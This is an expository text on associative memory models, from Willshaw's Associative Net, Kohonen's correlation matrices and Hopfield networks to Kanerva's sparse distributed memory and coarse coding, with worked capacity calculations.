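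In a nervous system, the input lines would be axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, and the output lines would be dendrites. The switches would be synapses like those Hebb proposed, except that they change all at once rather than gradually. Willshaw and his coauthors did not expect to find exactly this circuit in the brain, but the neuroscientist David Marr published a theory of the cerebellum with much the same logic in the same year. In it, each Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's output neuron, acts as one output line. About 200,000 fibers cross its dendrites, and it can learn to fire in about 200 different contexts. Willshaw considered this the best evidence that the net mattered to biology, but noted that nobody had yet verified that these synapses change with learning.

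### How many pairs fit

How much a large net can hold follows from a short calculation. Take *N* lines in each direction and patterns with *M* active lines chosen at random. One pair turns on *M*² of the *N*² switches, so after *R* pairs the fraction of switches that are on is

p = 1 − (1 − M²/N²)ᴿ ≈ 1 − exp(−RM²/N²)

which gives

R = (N/M)² ln(1/(1 − p))

A wrong output line fires only if all *M* of its crossings with the cue are on. The chance of this is about *p*ᴹ, so about *Np*ᴹ wrong lines fire at each recall. If one such error is acceptable, then *Np*ᴹ = 1, or

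M = log₂N / log₂(1/p)

In a very large net, choosing *M* lines out of *N* takes about *M* log₂*N* bits of information. The *R* output patterns together hold *RM* log₂*N* bits in *N*² switches, each of which could hold one bit at most. Inserting the expressions for *R* and *M* gives

efficiency = log₂(1/p) × ln(1/(1 − p))

This is largest when *p* = ½, with half of the switches on. The first factor is then 1 and the second is ln 2, so the efficiency is about 69 percent. Each pattern should have *M* = log₂*N* active lines, and the net then holds (*N*/*M*)² ln 2 pairs. C. N. Mooers had already found the same optimum in 1954 for coded punched cards in a filing system, which carry the most information, ln 2 bits per site, when half the sites have holes.

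With *N* = 1,024, log₂*N* is 10. A net of this size has about a million switches and holds 102.4² × 0.693, or about 7,270 pairs. Each recall produces the ten correct lines and about one false one. Each line belongs to about 71 patterns. If no two patterns could share a line, only 102 patterns would fit. A Correlograph with 1,024 positions is just as efficient, but it has only 1,024 storage places and holds seven pairs.

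The net therefore stores seven times as many patterns as it has lines on each side, although it recalls them one at a time. Two patterns with ten lines each out of 1,024 have a line in common only about one time in eleven. As with the connections in Hebb's cell assemblies, the switches are shared by fewer memories than the lines are. The store is distributed by Willshaw's definition, even though about 69 percent of the switches that are on are used by only one stored pair.

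Real nets approach the 69 percent limit slowly. Willshaw's fuller calculation, which includes the information needed to eliminate the false line, gives an efficiency of about 53 percent for 1,024 lines and 58 percent for a million. Uneven pattern sizes also reduce capacity. If the number of active lines varies randomly around an average, even an infinitely large net reaches only 53 percent and holds about a quarter as many pairs.

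### Why patterns must be sparse

The number of active lines has to be small, but it can also be too small. With half the switches on, a net of 1,024 lines behaves as follows:

| Active lines per pattern | Pairs stored | False lines per recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,070 | about 32 |
| 10 | 7,270 | about 1 |
| 20 | 1,817 | less than 0.01 |
| 100 | 73 | practically none |

Patterns of five lines use few switches, but too many wrong lines reach a threshold of five. With patterns of a hundred lines, this error is extremely unlikely, but each stored pair uses 10,000 switches. Capacity falls with the square of the pattern size, so dense patterns fill the net after far fewer pairs.

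The net needs the threshold as well as sparse patterns. During recall with ten-line patterns, each correct line receives ten signals and each wrong line receives about five. The 1,014 wrong lines together receive about 5,000 signals, compared with 100 on the correct lines. Without the threshold, the output would be mostly crosstalk. The threshold removes nearly all of it, because a wrong line very rarely receives all ten signals.

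Willshaw also analyzed nets for dense patterns, in which every line carries +1 or −1 with equal probability. In one, each switch recorded whether its two lines had agreed more often than they had disagreed. Its efficiency peaked at about 17 percent, where up to 12 percent of the recalled values were wrong. Another kept the full running count at every crossing, much like Teuvo Kohonen's matrices for associative memory. Its efficiency was about 4 percent with 100 lines and below 1 percent with 10,000, partly because storing the counts takes up space. Both nets had a threshold on the output, so the threshold alone does not make sharing efficient either.

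### Damage and faulty cues

A net loaded to its limit has little protection against damage. If a tenth of the active switches in the 1,024-line net fail at random, a correct line receives all ten signals only about a third of the time, so with the threshold at ten the net loses most of each pattern. Lowering the threshold to eight recovers more than nine of the ten correct lines on average, but also activates nearly 30 wrong ones.

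The remedy is to use larger patterns and store fewer of them. In 1970 Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins worked out the best settings for a net with a million lines in each direction:

| Active switches that survive | Active lines per pattern | Pairs stored | Bits per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.54 |
| 90% | 31 | 370 million | 0.18 |
| 75% | 43 | 160 million | 0.10 |
| 50% | 84 | 39 million | 0.044 |

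A net can thus lose half of its active switches and still recall accurately if it has never held more than about a fortieth of what an intact net could hold. In the Associative Net, resistance to damage comes from spare capacity set aside beforehand, although it is often presented as an inherent benefit of distributed storage.

The two authors first claimed that an incomplete cue has the same effect as damage, but Willshaw corrected this in the thesis. If three lines are missing from a cue of ten, every correct output line still receives seven signals, so a threshold of seven activates them all. Damage removes different numbers of signals from different lines, so no single threshold works for all of them. Extra lines in a cue do more harm than missing ones. With a million lines, the best efficiency is 17 percent if half of the correct lines are missing and a tenth of the cue's active lines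 are wrong. It is 11 percent if a tenth of the correct lines are missing and half of the active lines are wrong.

Real neurons also connect to only a fraction of the cells around them. Graham and Willshaw, in *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, calculated the effect for a net with 48,000 inputs and 6,144 outputs, where an input pattern has 1,440 active lines. They let the required number of output units with the highest scores fire, instead of using a fixed threshold, and the score allowed for how many active inputs each unit was connected to. The fully connected net held 5,122 pairs at an efficiency of 3.9 percent, while a net with 1 percent of the connections held 694 pairs at an efficiency of 53 percent. Input patterns of 1,440 lines are much too dense for a fully connected net, but at 1 percent connectivity each output unit receives only about 14 of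 those lines, close to the ideal log₂ 6,144 ≈ 12.6. Sparse connections can therefore make up for dense patterns. Noise is harder to compensate for, and the best of their three scoring methods reached an efficiency of 5.7 percent when 40 percent of the active lines in the cue were wrong.

### Fragments, sequences and overload

The net can also recall a whole pattern from one of its parts, as the Holophone was designed to do, if each pattern is stored as its own partner. Recall from any half of a pattern then requires about 2 log₂*N* active lines, and the maximum efficiency halves to about 35 percent. Willshaw simulated a net of 64 lines holding 20 patterns of 12 lines each. Given six of a pattern's 12 lines, the net recalled nine of the patterns without error. When he fed the output back in as input until it settled, 14 were perfect, but the total number of errors hardly changed because feedback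 made some of the other patterns worse.

Feedback also allows the net to store a sequence, with each pattern paired with the next. In a fully loaded net of 64 lines, errors built up from step to step, and the output soon bore no resemblance to the sequence. With a lighter load of 20 patterns of ten lines each, the net ran through the whole cycle. It settled into the cycle even when the cue was missing six of its ten lines.

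Storing new pairs in a full net turns on more switches, which makes every recall less reliable. Willshaw tried turning off old switches at random whenever new ones went on, so that the number of switches that were on stayed constant and old pairs gradually faded. In a simulation with 64 lines and 79 stored pairs, a new pair lasted only until about two and a half more pairs had been stored, and adjusting the settings did not make it last much longer.

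## Adding memories together in connection weights

In the Associative Net, a switch that is already on cannot record that a second memory also uses it. A connection can record more if it holds a number that every new memory raises or lowers. A short calculation gives the crosstalk between memories stored this way.

### From the Lernmatrix to the correlation matrix

The German engineer Karl Steinbuch described an early relative of these memories, the Lernmatrix (learning matrix), in 1961. Aumann (2007), in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, describes it as a circuit that imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex. One set of lines stood for properties and crossed a second set that stood for meanings. In the learning phase, the circuit received a set of properties together with its meaning, and connections formed between them. In the recall phase,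 either one brought up the other. ZKM's museum page *Lernmatrix* shows a 1969 machine that reads five vowels through photocells and uses 200 relays to learn and recognize them. Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005) recall in *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005* that Steinbuch's work was not widely known at first because it was in German.

Each meaning in the Lernmatrix had its own line, so examples of the letter A shared connections with each other but not with examples of E. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen, James Anderson and Kaoru Nakano published models in which both sides of an association could be patterns over many units. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, treated a memory trace as the activities of a group of neurons at one moment, and changed each weight in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Nakano's network, the Associatron,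 recalled a whole item from a part of it. Nakano and Nagumo (1971), in *Information Processing Using a Model of Associative Memory*, had already simulated it with 180 neurons and built a version with 25. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, gave the fullest analysis of the linear case.

### The storage rule and its crosstalk

Kohonen's memory stores pairs, each made of a key vector *q* and a data vector *x*. Every key unit has a connection to every data unit. To store a pair, one adds to each weight the activity of its key unit times the activity of its data unit. If one writes the weights as a table *M*, with a row for each data unit and a column for each key unit, the rule for all pairs together is

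M = x₁q₁ᵀ + x₂q₂ᵀ + x₃q₃ᵀ + …

Here *xq*ᵀ is the table of all products of a number from *x* with a number from *q*. (Kohonen also multiplies everything by a scaling constant.) For recall, each data unit takes the dot product of its row of weights with the key, which amounts to multiplying *M* by the key. With the first key this gives

Mq₁ = (q₁ · q₁)x₁ + (q₂ · q₁)x₂ + (q₃ · q₁)x₃ + …

If the keys have length 1, then *q*₁ · *q*₁ = 1 and the first term is exactly the wanted data. The other terms are crosstalk, each consisting of another stored item multiplied by the dot product of its key with the key in use. If all the keys are orthogonal, these terms are zero and recall is perfect, even though every weight may include a contribution from every pair.

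A memory with four key units and three data units can hold these two pairs:

- key *q*₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with data *x*₁ = (4, 0, 2)
- key *q*₂ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) with data *x*₂ = (2, 2, −2)

Both keys use all four units, but their dot product is zero.

| Data unit | Added by pair 1 | Added by pair 2 | Weights after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
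| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |

The first key gives data unit 1 a total of 0.5 × (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 4. The other two units receive 0 and 2, so the output is exactly *x*₁. The second key produces 2, 2 and −2, which is exactly *x*₂. The third data unit's first two weights are zero because the two traces cancel there, but each key still recovers the correct value for that unit.

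If the second key is changed to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), its dot product with the first is 0.5. The first key then recalls *x*₁ plus half of *x*₂, or (5, 1, 1) instead of (4, 0, 2). The second recalls (4, 2, −1) instead of (2, 2, −2). Crosstalk raises some values and lowers others, and nothing in the output shows which part is wrong.

A layer of *N* key units can have at most *N* orthogonal keys, so a linear memory with this rule cannot hold more than *N* arbitrary pairs without error. In practice errors start much earlier, because keys are seldom exactly orthogonal. If each key value is randomly +1/√*N* or −1/√*N*, the dot product of two keys is typically about 1/√*N* in size. With *P* stored pairs and data values of +1 and −1, the crosstalk on each value is typically about √(*P*/*N*). For 1,000 key units and 100 pairs that is 0.32, and thresholding at zero gives the wrong sign for fewer than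 one value in a thousand. With 1,000 pairs the crosstalk is typically as large as the signal, and about 16 percent of the values have the wrong sign.

Kohonen noted that patterns with many zeros are usually close to orthogonal, for the same reason that small cell assemblies share few cells.

### Partial keys and missing connections

A key that is only partly known still works if it overlaps strongly with the original. Kohonen was more concerned with the number of connections, which becomes enormous when both patterns are large. The memory can still work with a random selection of them, though with more noise. For one stored pair with key values of +1 and −1, about 100 connections per data unit keep the noise to a tenth of the signal, however many units a long key has. Sparse keys reduce crosstalk but need more connections. If 80 percent of the key's values are zero, the memory needs 500 connections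 per data unit, because only a fifth of them carry a signal.

Kohonen tested such a memory on a computer, using a grid of 140 inputs and 4,000 memory elements. Each element connected two inputs picked at random, so most of the 9,730 possible pairs had no connection. The memory held two on-off pictures, each associated with itself. Kohonen then presented part of each picture as a key and counted every output above 5.5 as active. The memory reconstructed both pictures, with some gaps where connections were missing. A third key, which had little in common with either picture, produced only minor crosstalk. The simulation showed that the memory could tolerate missing connections and incomplete keys, but storing just two pictures did little to test its capacity.

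Kohonen also proposed a way to make better use of a fixed number of connections. Connections that stay at zero contribute nothing, so the network can replace them with new ones in random places. In Kohonen's calculation for a single repeated pair, with a fifth of the units active on each side, continued replacement would reduce the noise to a fifth.

### What feedback adds

In a linear memory, a cue that mixes two keys retrieves the same mixture of their stored items. If the cue is 60 percent one key and 40 percent another, the output is 60 percent of the first key's item plus 40 percent of the second's. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) called such an output generally meaningless and described a network that settles on one of the two items.

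In Hopfield's network, all the units connect to one another, and the same units hold the cue and the answer. Each unit is either on or off. Hopfield wrote these states as 0 and 1, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic simpler. The weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. This is Kohonen's rule with every pattern as its own partner, except that no unit connects to itself. To recall a pattern, the network starts with its units set to the cue, then updates them one at a time in random order. A unit goes to +1 if its total input is positive and to −1 if negative, and the process ends when no unit changes any more.

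Here are two orthogonal patterns in eight units, with a cue that matches pattern A except in the first unit:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cue | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total input | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |

Every input has the same sign as pattern A. When the first unit updates, it changes to +1, and the network stays in pattern A from then on.

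Hopfield proved that the process must come to rest by defining a quantity called the energy. With *Tᵢⱼ* for the weight between units *i* and *j*, and *Sᵢ* for the state of unit *i*, it is

E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. The part of *E* that involves one unit is minus its state times its total input. An update gives the state the same sign as the input, which makes this part as low as it can be. No update can therefore raise the energy, and since there are only finitely many states, the network eventually stops. In the example, the energy falls from −12 to −24. The argument requires the weight from *i* to *j* to equal the weight from *j* to *i*, which is not generally true of real neurons. Hopfield also simulated networks with connections in only one direction between any two units. They made more errors but still settled into stable states.

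For weights built by the storage rule, the energy is also

E = −½[(A · S)² + (B · S)² + …] + constant

The energy is low wherever the current state overlaps strongly with one stored pattern, so the patterns lie at the bottom of valleys. Because the overlaps are squared, a pattern with every sign reversed has an equally deep valley. Other valleys correspond to no stored pattern. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five random patterns, about 85 percent of random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its reverse. Another 10 percent ended in stable states of no obvious meaning, and the rest came very close to a stored pattern. If the starting state differed from a stored pattern in at most five units, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 percent of the time.

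Similar patterns can merge. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units, two of them similar to each other. When these two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, they usually remained distinct but shifted, and when they differed in 10, they often fused into one.

### The limit for dense patterns

Hopfield estimated that a network of *N* units can hold about 0.15*N* random patterns before recall breaks down. When a network of 100 units stored five patterns, nearly all were perfectly stable. When it stored 15, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to states quite unlike the stored pattern.

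The cause is the same crosstalk as in the linear memory. If the network starts in a stored pattern, that pattern's own trace gives each unit an input of about *N* with the correct sign. The other patterns add random contributions that typically total √(*PN*), so the signal-to-noise ratio is √(*N*/*P*). With 200 patterns in 1,000 units, the ratio is about 2.2, and only about 1 percent of the units would flip to the wrong state if all of them updated once. That error rate would be tolerable without feedback. Feedback corrects errors in a lightly loaded network, but in an overloaded one the wrong units disturb others, which then disturb still more, and the state moves far away from the pattern.

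In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated how many patterns a Hopfield network can store before recall fails. The network's energy has the same form as that of certain disordered magnets, called spin glasses, and they applied methods from spin-glass physics to very large networks. Up to 0.138 patterns per unit, the network has a stable state very close to each stored pattern. At this limit, the state differs from the pattern in about 1.5 percent of the units, and beyond it the state abruptly vanishes. A network of 1,000 units can thus hold about 138 patterns, each recalled with about 15 wrong units. Amit and his coauthors noted that the true limit might be slightly higher because their method used an approximation.

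Other researchers had proved a much lower limit of *N*/(2 ln *N*), which is about 72 patterns for 1,000 units. Amit and colleagues showed that the two results agree, because the lower limit applies when every unit must be correct. The fraction of wrong units falls very quickly below 0.138 patterns per unit, but in a large network even a tiny fraction amounts to several units.

In their analysis, above about 0.05 patterns per unit, some unwanted valleys that resemble no stored pattern have lower energy than the patterns. The patterns remain stable because high barriers surround them. Below about 0.03 patterns per unit, blends of three patterns are also stable, so even a lightly loaded network can settle on a mixture.

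Storing more patterns than the limit allows ruins all of them. Hopfield found that capping the weights prevents this. If each weight must stay between −3 and +3, new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and the recent ones remain available. The network also works with very low-precision weights. When Hopfield replaced each weight with its sign, the number of patterns the network could hold at a given error rate fell by only about a third.

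An overloaded network can still distinguish stored patterns from new ones. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, and none was stable. But the units changed more slowly at first when the network started in a stored pattern than when it started in an unfamiliar one, and this difference identified most of the stored patterns. As with the Holophone, recognizing an item is much easier than reconstructing it.

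### Why sparse patterns raise the limit

The limit of 0.138 applies to patterns in which half of the units are on. In 1988 the physicists Mikhail Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman showed that a network with feedback can hold far more patterns if only a small fraction *f* of the units is active in each. In their model, each unit is 1 or 0, and the storage rule subtracts the average activity *f* from each value before multiplying, so the crosstalk averages to zero. The threshold must also be above zero.

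The gain follows from the same comparison of signal and noise. During recall only the *fN* active units send signals, so the input to a unit that should be on is about *fN* higher than the input to one that should be off. The noise also shrinks, because a typical stored pattern now changes most weights very little. It comes to about √(*PNf*³), which makes the ratio of signal to noise

fN / √(PNf³) = √(N/(Pf))

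For dense patterns the ratio was √(*N*/*P*). If one unit in a hundred is active, a network can store a hundred times as many patterns at the same ratio. Part of this gain is lost again because sparse patterns need a better ratio. When only 1 percent of the units should be on, false activity in another 1 percent already doubles the pattern. Keeping the false units fewer than the correct ones requires the square of the ratio to be at least about 2 ln(1/*f*), so the number of patterns is limited to about

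P = N / (2f ln(1/f))

With 1 percent of the units active, the formula gives about 11 patterns per unit, and with 0.1 percent it gives about 72. It applies to very large networks with very sparse patterns, and smaller networks hold fewer patterns per unit than it predicts.

Sparse patterns also contain less information, which accounts for most of the increase in the number of memories. A dense pattern over 1,024 units contains 1,024 bits, while a pattern with 10 active units out of 1,024 contains only about 78. In the sparse limit, the total stored information approaches 0.72 bits per connection, compared with at most 0.14 for the dense network. Reducing activity to 1 percent therefore multiplies the number of memories by about 80, but the information by only about five. The Associative Net already had this advantage, storing 7,270 pairs with 1,024 lines, while a Hopfield network of the same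 size holds about 141 dense patterns.

### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

In both kinds of network, capacity depends on the size of the patterns, because more connections require more units. Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory (1988) removes this restriction by placing a large set of units between the key and the data. In *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (1993), Kanerva explains it as a modified computer memory. In an ordinary computer, an address selects one storage location. Kanerva's addresses are 1,000 bits long, and far too many addresses are possible for each to have its own location. The memory therefore has a million locations at randomly chosen addresses, and any address activates all the locations close to it.

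Two addresses are close if they differ in few bits. Two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 bits and rarely in fewer than 450. In Kanerva's example, an address activates every location within 447 bits of it, or about 445 of the million locations.

Each location contains 1,000 counters, one for each bit of the words in the memory. To store a word, every active location adds 1 to the counter for each bit that is 1 and subtracts 1 from the counter for each bit that is 0. This stores the word in about 445 locations, on top of whatever they already contain. To read the word back, the memory receives its address again, adds up the active locations' counters for each bit, and outputs 1 where the total is positive and 0 elsewhere.

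Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random words. All 445 copies of the wanted word contribute to the total. Each other word has an average of 0.2 copies in the active locations, so the other words together contribute about 2,000 copies. Their bits are 1 as often as 0, so they mostly cancel. Kanerva's formula gives a signal of 445 and noise of about 53, so errors are extremely rare. An address with a few wrong bits still activates many of the same locations and usually retrieves the same word.

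Storing several noisy versions of a pattern averages out their noise. Kanerva stored nine versions of a picture of a circle, each with 20 percent of its 256 bits wrong, and used each version as its own address. Using a tenth noisy version as an address then retrieved a cleaner circle than any of the nine, and using that output as the next address gave a nearly perfect one.

The word "sparse" in Kanerva's "sparse distributed memory" refers to the locations, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible addresses. The stored words are dense, with about half of their bits equal to 1. But the pattern of active locations is also sparse, with 445 of a million active, and dissimilar addresses produce nearly orthogonal patterns. The second stage, from locations to counters, is Kohonen's correlation matrix with these patterns as keys. The design thus turns dense keys into sparse ones before it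 adds the memories together.

A Kanerva memory with a million locations can hold about 96,000 words if one bit in a thousand may be wrong. For reliable recall from imperfect addresses, Kanerva recommends storing between 10,000 and 50,000. A Hopfield network for words of the same length holds about 138, but it has only about a million weights, while Kanerva's memory has a billion counters. According to an analysis that Kanerva cites, the two designs have the same capacity per storage element. The advantage of Kanerva's design is that doubling the number of locations doubles the number of words it can hold without changing their length, whereas a Hopfield network can grow only if its patterns get longer.

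### More capacity without shared weights

The limit of 0.138 patterns per unit depends on the squared terms in Hopfield's energy function. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced them with functions that rise more steeply, so the closest pattern counts for much more than the others. With an exponential function, the number of random patterns that such a "modern Hopfield network" can hold grows exponentially with the number of units. The Gradient's *Don't Forget About Associative Memories* reports that a 2020 analysis found a network of this type in the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Attention compares a query vector with a set of keys and returns a weighted average of the data associated with those keys.

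In the earlier example with overlapping keys, the linear memory produced crosstalk because it added the two data vectors in proportion to the dot products, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the dot products by 10, taking exponentials and scaling the results to add up to 1 changes the proportions to 0.993 and 0.007. The output is then about (3.99, 0.01, 1.97), very close to the correct (4, 0, 2).

This calculation needs the dot product with each key separately, so it cannot use the summed matrix *M*, in which the keys are already mixed. Attention therefore stores a separate key and data vector for every position in the text. Because the number of stored values grows with every new item, the higher capacity does not show that more memories fit into the same shared weights.

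Bricken's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), shows that in Kanerva's memory the overlap between two sets of active locations falls roughly exponentially as their addresses move apart. Reading from the counters therefore weights the stored words much as attention does, although each location holds what Bricken calls "a superposition of multiple patterns". The memory needs a large number of locations, each with its own full set of counters.

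## Coarse coding and shared units in parallel distributed processing

The memory models of the 1970s were built to store whatever patterns they were given. Kohonen and Willshaw asked how many patterns could share a set of connections, and it hardly mattered what the individual units stood for. Around 1980, psychologists and computer scientists began using similar networks to model knowledge. The choice of patterns then became important, because it determines which things a network treats as alike.

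### From stored patterns to concepts

Psychologists often drew knowledge as a semantic network, a diagram in which nodes stand for concepts and labeled links stand for the relations between them. In a 1981 chapter, *Implementing Semantic Networks in Parallel Hardware*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed building these networks from patterns across groups of units, instead of the obvious way, which gives every node its own unit and every link its own connection. One group holds a pattern for the first thing in a fact, a second for the relation, and a third for the other thing. A fourth group, connected to all three, responds to combinations of these patterns.

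Once this network has stored the fact that Clyde the elephant is gray, the patterns for "Clyde" and "color" together bring up the pattern for "gray". If another elephant, Elmer, has a pattern similar to Clyde's, the network answers "gray" for Elmer too, even though it has stored nothing about his color. One drawback of this design, noted in *Learning Semantic Features* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1984), is that each group can hold only one pattern at a time, so the network can deal with only one fact of a given kind at once.

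Hinton made the general case for such patterns in a 1984 technical report, which became the basis of the 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) explain in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that contains the chapter, that their group chose this name because they were studying general processing systems, "not merely memories". According to Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, the group wanted an alternative to theories that treat the mind as a program applying rules to discrete symbols. Such theories had trouble with knowledge that is only partly regular. For example, "kept" changes the vowel of "keep" but still adds a regular-sounding ending. If words are patterns over shared units, "kept" can use the same units as regular verbs for the features they have in common.

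In the 1986 chapter's definition of a distributed representation, each pattern covers many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. A habit with a thousand cells of its own, scattered over the cortex of one of Lashley's rats, would not qualify, because those cells would belong to only one pattern. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton compares "distributed" to "moving". An object moves only relative to something else, and a code is distributed only relative to a particular set of things. A unit that switches on for every four-letter word beginning with HE is a local code for that set of words, but it is part of a distributed code for each word in the set.

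Hinton and colleagues assumed separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentences. They expected patterns to share units within each module, not to spread over the whole brain. This is close to Lashley's later view of the cortex.

### Completion, generalization and new concepts

People can usually find a memory from a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician. An ordinary computer can calculate an item's address from such a description only if the description contains no errors and is of a kind the programmer foresaw. A network like Hopfield's can instead complete the pattern from the units the description switches on. Hinton and colleagues interpret each unit as representing a small property, or "microfeature", and each weight as a weak rule for inferring one property from another. The network settles on a pattern that violates these rules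 less than similar patterns do.

A pattern can be stable because the network stored it, or because the weight changes for several other patterns happen to support it. In his simulations, Hopfield counted stable states that the network had not stored as failures. Hinton and his coauthors believed such a state could be a plausible reconstruction, which the person remembering might not be able to tell from a real memory. They thought this matched psychological evidence that people rebuild memories instead of retrieving literal copies.

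Shared units also help a network generalize. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. The chapter describes in words how a network could do this, and a small calculation can illustrate it. Suppose each kind of ape is represented by four active units, two shared by all apes and two specific to that kind. The output for "likes onions" is the sum of the weights from the active units, and all weights start at zero. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network raises the weights from the four chimpanzee units equally until the output is 1, which makes each weight 0.25. Two of these units are also active for gorillas, so the output for gorillas is now 0.5.

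The network may then learn about gibbons and orangutans, going over all the facts until every reading is correct:

| Facts learned | Weight of each shared ape unit | Weight of each chimpanzee unit | Reading for gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gibbons and orangutans like them too | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Gibbons and orangutans do not like them | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

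If all three kinds of ape like onions, most of the knowledge moves to the units they share. If only chimpanzees do, most of it moves to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. The reading for gorillas then falls but stays above zero, as the chapter suggests a person's estimate would.

The network's response to gorillas comes from the same crosstalk that spoils recall in Kohonen's memory when two keys overlap. Orthogonal patterns would prevent it, but the network would then learn nothing about gorillas from chimpanzees. Crosstalk is therefore harmful in a list of unrelated items but helpful when similar things behave alike. A local code can also generalize if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals, and Hinton and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to separate local from distributed codes cleanly.

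The third benefit is in adding new concepts, each of which a local code requires to have a spare unit with suitable connections already in place. In the chapter's example, each of a million units connects at random to 10,000 others. A unit has a one in 100 chance of connecting to any particular unit, and a one in a trillion chance of connecting to six particular units. The chance that any of the million units is suitable is therefore one in a million. Designs with several layers of intermediate units can avoid this problem, but they use several units for every effective connection.

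In a distributed code, a new concept is a new stable pattern over the existing units, and small changes to many weights can create it. One concept can gradually split into two similar ones. A random pattern would be a poor choice because giving it the right effects would require large weight changes that disturb other knowledge. A new concept needs no new units, but it does use some of the limited capacity of the shared weights.

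### Large zones and accurate positions

Hinton and colleagues show that a code can be more precise when each unit responds to many things, using the example of a dot's position in a square. If each horizontal position and each vertical position had its own unit, two dots would create a binding problem, because nobody could tell which horizontal position belonged with which vertical one. A local code avoids this by dividing the square into small zones with one unit each. But a hundred units give only ten zones along each side, and a hundred zones along each side would take 10,000 units. In *k* dimensions, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units.

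Coarse coding uses large, overlapping zones instead. Each of *n* units switches on when the dot is inside its own circle of radius *r*, and the circles' centers are scattered at random. Accuracy here means the number of different on-off patterns that occur as the dot crosses the square in a straight line. The pattern changes each time the dot enters or leaves a circle, so the number of patterns is about twice the number of circles on its path.

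The path meets every circle whose center lies within a distance *r* of it. In a square with sides of length 1, about 2*rn* of the *n* centers lie in this strip of width 2*r*, so the dot produces about 4*rn* patterns. A hundred circles of radius 0.1 give about 40 distinguishable positions along the path, compared with ten for the local code, and circles of radius 0.2 give about 80. With the larger circles, each active unit narrows the position down less, but the dot lies in about 13 circles at once instead of three, and the region where they all overlap is small.

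In three dimensions, the strip becomes a tube with a cross-section proportional to *r*². In *k* dimensions, the cross-section is proportional to *r* to the power *k* − 1, so

accuracy ∝ n × rᵏ⁻¹

It takes six numbers to describe an edge that stops at some point in three-dimensional space. For such a feature, doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate with the same number of units. The chapter calls the idea that larger zones lead to sloppier representations "entirely wrong". But in one dimension, enlarging the zones doesn't improve accuracy, because an interval has two ends whatever its length.

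Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, analyzed a more regular version, in which *D* coarse grids replace one fine grid. Each coarse cell is *D* fine cells wide, and each grid is shifted diagonally by one fine cell from the one before. With three grids, three neighboring points on a diagonal switch on these coarse cells:

| Point | Cell in grid 1 | Cell in grid 2 | Cell in grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
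| (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (5, 5) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Each point activates its own combination of coarse cells, though no single cell is specific to one point. To read the position, every active coarse cell gives one vote to each fine cell inside it, and only the correct fine cell gets *D* votes. The *D* coarse grids each have *Dᵏ* times fewer cells than the fine grid, so together they have *Dᵏ*⁻¹ times fewer. Sullins notes that a fine grid with 100 values for each of ten parameters would need 10²⁰ cells. Ten coarse grids would need 10¹¹, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain.

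### What happens when features crowd together

If the points (3, 3) and (5, 5) are both present, they switch on cell (1, 1) in the first grid and cells (1, 1) and (2, 2) in each of the other two. These include all three cells for (4, 4), so the vote also gives a point there, where none exists. A local code would have shown the two points correctly.

Hinton and colleagues note that coarse coding works only if the features present at any moment are relatively sparse. As a rule of thumb, they suggest making the zones about as wide as the distance between features that occur together. In the terms Hinton uses in his lecture, the code gains accuracy but loses resolution. Accuracy depends on how far a single point must move before the pattern changes, and resolution depends on how close two points can be and still be distinguished.

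Coarse coding improves on a local code by using units that would otherwise be idle most of the time. An on-off unit that is active half the time can carry one bit of information, while a unit that is active 1 percent of the time carries only about 0.08 bits. Larger zones make each unit active more often. If features are so dense that the units of a local code would already be active half the time, larger zones only make the code worse.

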